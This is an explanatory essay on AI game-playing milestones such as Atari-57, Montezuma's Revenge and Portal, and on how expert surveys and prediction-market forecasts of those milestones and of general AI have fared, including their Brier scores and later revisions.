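An AI with a failure rate of 5% has a 0.95⁶⁰ chance, or about 4.6%, of passing all 60 games, and an AI with a higher failure rate has a smaller chance. If an AI does pass all 60, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 5%. To reach the same conclusion while allowing one failure, they need 93 games. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, they need 299 games without a failure.

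As with Atari-57, an AI with a perfect result could still fail dozens of other games in the library. The games must also be drawn at random, not chosen because they are well known or run best.

People would also do badly on such a test. Suppose the pass mark for each game is the level that nine out of ten players reach. If a typical person's results in different games are independent, the chance of passing all 60 is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. Results are probably not independent, because good players tend to be good at many games, but most people would still fail at least one. Read strictly, the library milestone requires more than human-level play. A fairer test would have people play all 60 games too, and the AI would need to pass as many as a typical person does.

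The time and money required are manageable. Sixty games at 20 hours each come to 1,200 hours, which is 50 days of continuous play on one machine or 20 hours on 60 machines. Having ten people play each game would take 12,000 hours and, at $15 an hour, cost $180,000, far less than AI companies spend on a single training run.

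## What years forecasters gave, and how the forecasts turned out

AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave AI a 50% chance of mastering Atari games by 2026, and DeepMind's Agent57 probably did so in 2020. The researchers were too optimistic about several other games. In 2022, two years after Agent57, surveyed researchers gave almost the same date for general AI as the 2016 group had. Those surveyed in late 2024 expected it about 20 years sooner than the 2016 group, but most of that change came after the release of ChatGPT.

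### The 2016 forecast for Atari

AI Impacts asked when AI could outperform professional game testers on all Atari games with no game-specific knowledge. It mentioned Frostbite as a game that requires planning and had given DQN trouble. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2021, 50% by 2026 and 90% by 2031.

Only 19 people answered one version of the question and 20 the other, so these figures are rough. Both groups gave a 50% chance within ten years. But the people asked to name years for given probabilities gave a 90% chance within 15 years, while those asked to give probabilities for given years gave only a 60% chance within 20.

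When DeepMind announced Agent57, Katja Grace checked the result against the question in four steps.

She first asked whether Agent57 had beaten professional testers. It had in at least 49 of the games, because DeepMind's human scores for those came from the 2015 tester. She was less sure of the source of the other eight scores, but assumed a similar standard.

Grace thought Agent57 complied with the ban on game-specific knowledge under any likely meaning of the phrase, though she said she didn't know the technical details well. Agent57 learned every game with the same method and without being told the rules. DeepMind had designed parts of that method with particular hard games in mind, but this is a weaker kind of help than telling it the rules.

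The word "all" was the hardest to satisfy. Grace guessed that most respondents had the 57 standard games in mind, or at most the Atari 2600 library. She also argued that success on the 57 made success on the whole library likely, because Bellemare and colleagues had drawn 50 of them at random. They started from the 381 games then listed on Wikipedia and kept the 123 that had their own page, a single-player mode and no other obvious problem. If Agent57's method failed on six of those 123, a random 50 would miss all six about 4% of the time. But the sample gives no evidence about the other 258 games, many of which are obscure.

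Grace knew of no other problems with the result, but suggested waiting a few weeks. Critics later objected to calling such agents superhuman, but the survey question didn't require superhuman play.

She concluded that the task was more likely feasible than not. That seems right, mainly because "feasible" only meant that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. DeepMind didn't need to have played the other several hundred games, as long as it could have done so.

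### The gap between Atari and general AI

The 2016 survey's combined forecast gave an even chance of general AI, meaning machines that outdo people at every task, by 2061. That is 35 years after the date for Atari games.

Comparing the median answers for Atari and general AI is fairer. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* (2023), a blog post by a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, gives the median answer for general AI as 2056, 40 years after the survey. The median for Atari was ten years, so the gap is 30 years. The survey's 2061 date comes from its averaged curves instead, and Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and combining such curves takes judgement.

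If Agent57 met the Atari forecast in 2020, a forecaster who keeps the gap between Atari and general AI at 30 to 35 years would expect general AI between 2050 and 2055. A forecaster who thinks in proportions would reason that Atari took about four years instead of ten, and would cut the 40 to 45 years for general AI to between 16 and 18, which gives 2032 to 2034. The two estimates are about 20 years apart because they assume the experts made different kinds of error.

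### Brundage's Atari forecasts

In spring 2016, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, plotted the best mean and median human-normalized Atari scores published so far and extended the trends. He expected the best median to be around 190–250% by the end of the year. The following January, he wrote that the medians in two new DeepMind papers were near the bottom and the top of that range.

He then made a longer list of forecasts for the end of 2017 and gave his confidence in each. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, scored them with help from Marc Bellemare, one of the creators of the Arcade Learning Environment. These are the ones about Atari or general AI:

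| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score between 300% and 500% | 80% | True |
| Best median Atari score between 400% and 500% | 60% | True |
| Best mean Atari score between 1,500% and 4,000% | 60% | True |
| An agent matches an earlier agent's score with 5% of the data | 70% | True |
| An agent scores over 120% of the tester's score in Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False |
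| No human-level AI | 95% | True |

An agent called Ape-X had the best median score, 434%. Bellemare warned that Ape-X had used far more computing power than earlier agents, so its score partly reflected that extra power. Among agents with resources like those of 2016, one called Rainbow had the best median, 223%. If only those agents counted, all three forecasts of mean and median scores would have failed.

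Brundage summed up his results with a Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy:

Brier score = the average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Brundage reported 0.22 for his whole list, which is slightly better. His sum seems to include one forecast that he had decided to leave out, and without it the score is 0.21.

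His three forecasts of mean and median Atari scores average 0.12, and the other eight average about 0.25. Extending a measured trend by one year worked well, as he noticed himself, but relying on optimistic experts or a field's popularity did not. However, those three forecasts count as successes only if we ignore Bellemare's warning. If they count as failures, the score for the whole list rises to 0.30.

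Every time Brundage was wrong, he had expected too much progress. He expected a superhuman score in Montezuma's Revenge by the end of 2017, but no method beat even the average human at the game without demonstrations until 2018. His forecast about human-level AI, which he called "a bit of a freebie", was unrelated to his Atari graph.

### The other games in the 2016 survey

The survey covered seven game-playing tasks, and *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* judged whether AI had done each of them by February 2023:

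| Task | Years until 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Done by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1, 3, 5.5 | Yes |
| Beat people at Angry Birds | 2, 4, 6 | No |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2, 5, 10 | No |
| Play Atari well after 20 minutes of training | 2, 5, 10 | No |
| Win at Go with limited practice | 3.5, 8.5, 19.5 | No |
| Beat professionals at all Atari games | 5, 10, 15 | No |
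| Win any random computer game | 5, 10, 15 | No |

The Rethink Priorities researcher and Grace disagree about whether the Atari milestone was met. The researcher counted only what laboratories had publicly done, and nobody had published an agent that played every Atari game. Grace asked what a laboratory could do within a year, which is closer to the survey's wording.

The experts gave AI a 90% chance of beating people at Angry Birds by 2022. It hadn't happened, probably because no leading laboratory seriously tried. The researcher guessed that if laboratories had tried a year earlier, they would have had a 40–50% chance of managing two of four outstanding tasks, which included Angry Birds and the 20-minute Atari test.

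The researcher first counted the StarCraft milestone as met, then changed the verdict after a reader pointed out that DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of players but not the champions. Another reader thought AlphaStar would have beaten the champions too if its developers hadn't limited how fast it could act.

Across all 32 tasks in the survey, the experts' Brier score was 0.21. Counting the Atari library as done would raise it to about 0.24, so a single disputed game changes the whole group's score. The researcher also tested whether the experts' dates were generally too early or too late by stretching or shrinking them all. Dates one and a half times as far away would have scored 0.26, and dates two-thirds as far away would have scored 0.29. Both are worse than the actual score, so the experts had no strong overall bias in either direction. Shuffling their forecasts among the tasks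 gave 0.31, which suggests that they had some idea of which tasks would come first.

### General AI in the later surveys

AI Impacts repeated its survey three times. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, lists the date by which each group gave general AI an even chance. The table also has the dates for automating every occupation, which the surveys asked about separately:

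| Survey | General AI | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast wait for general AI fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT made the abilities of language models widely known. The 2022 survey was the first after Agent57, but its forecast date for general AI was only two years earlier than the 2016 survey's, and its date for automating every occupation was 26 years later. The surveys therefore provide no evidence that researchers took Agent57 as a sign that general AI was closer.

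*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from 2019, in which a new group of researchers gave 2060 for human-level machine intelligence. People who had also taken part in 2016 moved their combined date back from 2062 to 2076, despite three years of rapid progress on Atari, Go and other games.

AI Impacts collected the 2024 answers in December of that year but didn't publish them until September 2026, after much stronger models had appeared. It invited researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 10% responded, and it analysed 1,580 answers. Portfolio notes that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. The 2042 date may therefore be later than the date the whole field would give today.

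Researchers were still forecasting the Atari milestone as a future event in the survey's 2023 round, more than three years after DeepMind announced Agent57. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the 2,778 researchers in that round gave most milestones better than even odds of happening within ten years. TIME (2024) lists beating professional players at "all Atari games" as one of those milestones.

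Perhaps they took "all" literally, or many hadn't followed Atari research, which would make their forecasts less reliable. A reader of the Rethink Priorities post found a similar problem in the 2022 survey, where experts put several milestones about five years away although at least one had clearly been met already.

### Metaculus and Montezuma's Revenge

Metaculus's question on "weakly general" AI is the best-known forecast that includes an Atari game. One of its four conditions is that the system must learn Montezuma's Revenge well enough to "explore all 24 rooms", with under 100 hours of practice.

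No published result appears to meet that condition. A hundred hours of play is 21.6 million frames. MEME, the agent that passed the human score on all 57 Atari games with the least practice, needed up to 390 million frames per game, about 18 times as many. It also only had to reach a target score, which an agent can do without seeing all 24 rooms.

Forecasters have kept postponing the date. Metaculus's median forecast was 18 October 2025 when the question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened on Manifold, a play-money betting site. That date passed without a qualifying system. In August 2025 the median was April 2027, in November 2025 it was November 2027, and in July 2026 it was August 2028.

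Some postponement is normal, because if forecasters think an event is equally likely in any given month, each month without it moves their median back by a month. But in the 11 months from August 2025 to July 2026, the median moved back by 16 months, while AI models improved quickly at almost everything else.

Many people see the Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, as the obstacle to weakly general AI. One trader on Manifold bet against weakly general AI by the end of 2025 because of the game and the requirement for a unified system. The agents that play the game best can't hold a conversation, so they don't meet that requirement.

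Forecasts about the game itself suggest that it isn't the only cause. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) limits learning to 30 minutes, while the question on weakly general AI allows 100 hours. In December 2024 the median forecast for the 30-minute question was July 2025. It had moved to January 2026 by May 2025 and to February 2026 by October 2025. Forecasters thus expected AI to learn the game in half an hour well over a year before they expected weakly general AI. The comparison is loose, because only about 60 people had answered the 30-minute question and it may not require all 24 rooms. Still, if these forecasters were right, something other than the game accounts for most of the remaining wait.

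One candidate is Anthony's mathematics condition, which requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Modern language models learn from a large part of the web, where practice exams are common, so a company would have to filter them out and show that it had done so.

A general-purpose model might now manage Montezuma's Revenge without special training. GPT-6 Astra has finished a harder 3D game. It paused to think, but Anthony's 100-hour limit applies only to the amount of play. Astra's training data could also have included writing about Montezuma's Revenge, which is more help than any of the Atari agents had. A successful attempt could bring the date forward by years without any change in what AI can do.

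Forecasters were more accurate on an older question, which covered only one game and set no other conditions. For Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?* (2017), 90 forecasters estimated June 2019. Burda and colleagues' agent beat the average human score in 2018, and Go-Explore scored over 43,000 points in 2019. The estimate was off by about a year at most, depending on what counts as competency.

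### Random games from Steam

In a 2020 forum exchange, one person asked when an AI could play random games it hadn't trained on, from a catalog like Steam's, about as well as a casual player trying them for the first time.

A second person was very uncertain but thought the feat was more likely than not to take more than ten years, mainly because developers still had to train agents on individual games. This person also treated the arrival of general AI as the latest possible date for the feat, since a general AI could play the games too.

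The questioner expected it sooner, and gave a 38% chance by the end of 2026 and a median of about 2040. The exchange began with games, but these figures look like a forecast for general AI, because the questioner took them from a spreadsheet of timeline models and went on to discuss what would happen if "crazy AI" hadn't arrived by about 2026. If they are, the questioner would have to give game-playing of this kind at least a 38% chance by the same date.

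The reasoning behind the figures had little to do with games. In the model with the most weight, computing power was the main driver of progress, and the amount needed for general AI was equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of about 18 factors of ten. The questioner expected training runs to grow by three to five factors of ten in five years, which covers roughly a fifth of that range. Together with the other models, this gave a probability of 18% by the end of 2026. The success of ever-larger neural networks, including GPT-3 and DeepMind's game-playing programs, then helped raise it to 38%.

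The forecast also has an unusual shape, with a 38% chance of general AI in the first six years and only 12% in the next 14. The chance drops because the questioner thought that spending on computing couldn't keep growing tenfold every year or so, and that if general AI didn't come during the boom, it wouldn't come until people had new ideas.

Respondents to the 2016 survey had also given AI an even chance of winning any random computer game by 2026. By late 2026, no AI had clearly met either standard. The models that Ying and colleagues tested in February were far behind people, and the puzzle games that Astra solved for ARC Prize in September are much simpler than most games on Steam. A forecast of a 38% chance can easily be reasonable even though the event didn't happen.

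People are still betting on another similar Manifold question, *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer games*, which stood at 57% in December 2025. It requires amateur-level play with no practice. It is easier to satisfy than the original Steam question because the AI only has to succeed more than half the time. Programmers also get a few days to connect the AI to each game, and it is allowed to improve ten times more slowly than an amateur.

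### A dated forecast for a PlayStation 3 game

The closest thing to a dated forecast for the PlayStation 3 milestone covers only one game, Portal 2. In this 2011 puzzle game, released for the PlayStation 3 and PCs, the player gets through rooms by opening linked holes in walls and floors. Metaculus' *When will an AI agent be able to win Portal 2* (2024) requires the AI to win on its first run. In October 2025, when only 18 people had answered, the median was 30 July 2029, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2027 to April 2033.

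Eleven months later, Astra finished the first Portal. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes how an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze connected the model to the game. Software paused the game while Astra planned its inputs, then ran it just long enough to carry them out. The run took about 24 hours, or about two without the pauses. Astra made 3,336 tool calls, which would have cost $571 at normal prices.

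This makes 2029 look late for Portal 2, which is longer but works in much the same way. It doesn't settle the question, because Astra received the player's position as well as screenshots, and the original Portal is a famous 2007 game with many published solutions. CozyBlaze admitted that many problems remained and advised against treating the run as a benchmark.

Lumine 2's completed playthroughs are better evidence for the Grand Theft Auto V milestone because the agent played in real time from the screen image. They came too late in 2026 to influence any of the forecasts above.

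### Whether the games predicted the larger errors

Nobody yet knows how wrong the forecasts for general AI were, because it hasn't arrived by the surveys' definition. The best available check is how much researchers have changed their forecasts. If the 2024 group's date is closer to the truth, the 2016 group's date was about 19 years too late.

The early Atari result fits that, but most of the other game results don't. The experts' probabilities, as rounded by the Rethink Priorities researcher who scored the survey, implied that 2.7 of the seven game-playing tasks would be achieved by February 2023. Only poker was, or poker and Atari if Grace is right. If the probabilities were accurate and the seven outcomes independent, there would be about a 12% chance of one success or none, so this is weak evidence that the experts were too optimistic about games.

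The experts were too pessimistic about language and programming. Six of the survey's tasks were writing Python code, answering three kinds of question, writing a good school essay and writing a bestseller. By the same method, they expected only one of the six to happen by February 2023, and four did. These successes weren't independent, because a single language model can achieve several of them, but the gap between forecast and outcome is much larger than for games.

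AI's progress in mathematics has since been a bigger surprise. In 2016, the experts gave AI an even chance of winning the Putnam competition, a hard contest for university students, within 35 years, by 2051. Planned Obsolescence reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and that AI had found verified solutions to more than a dozen open research questions. The Putnam is a different exam, but these results make 2051 look decades too late.

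In early 2023, correcting the date for general AI using all seven games would have moved it slightly later. Using the Atari library alone would have moved it earlier, as would using the language tasks. The researchers did move it earlier that year. Because there are only seven game tasks, two of them involving Atari and all from one survey, the direction of the correction depends on which games are counted. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* also warns that accuracy on near-term tasks may not carry over to long-term ones.
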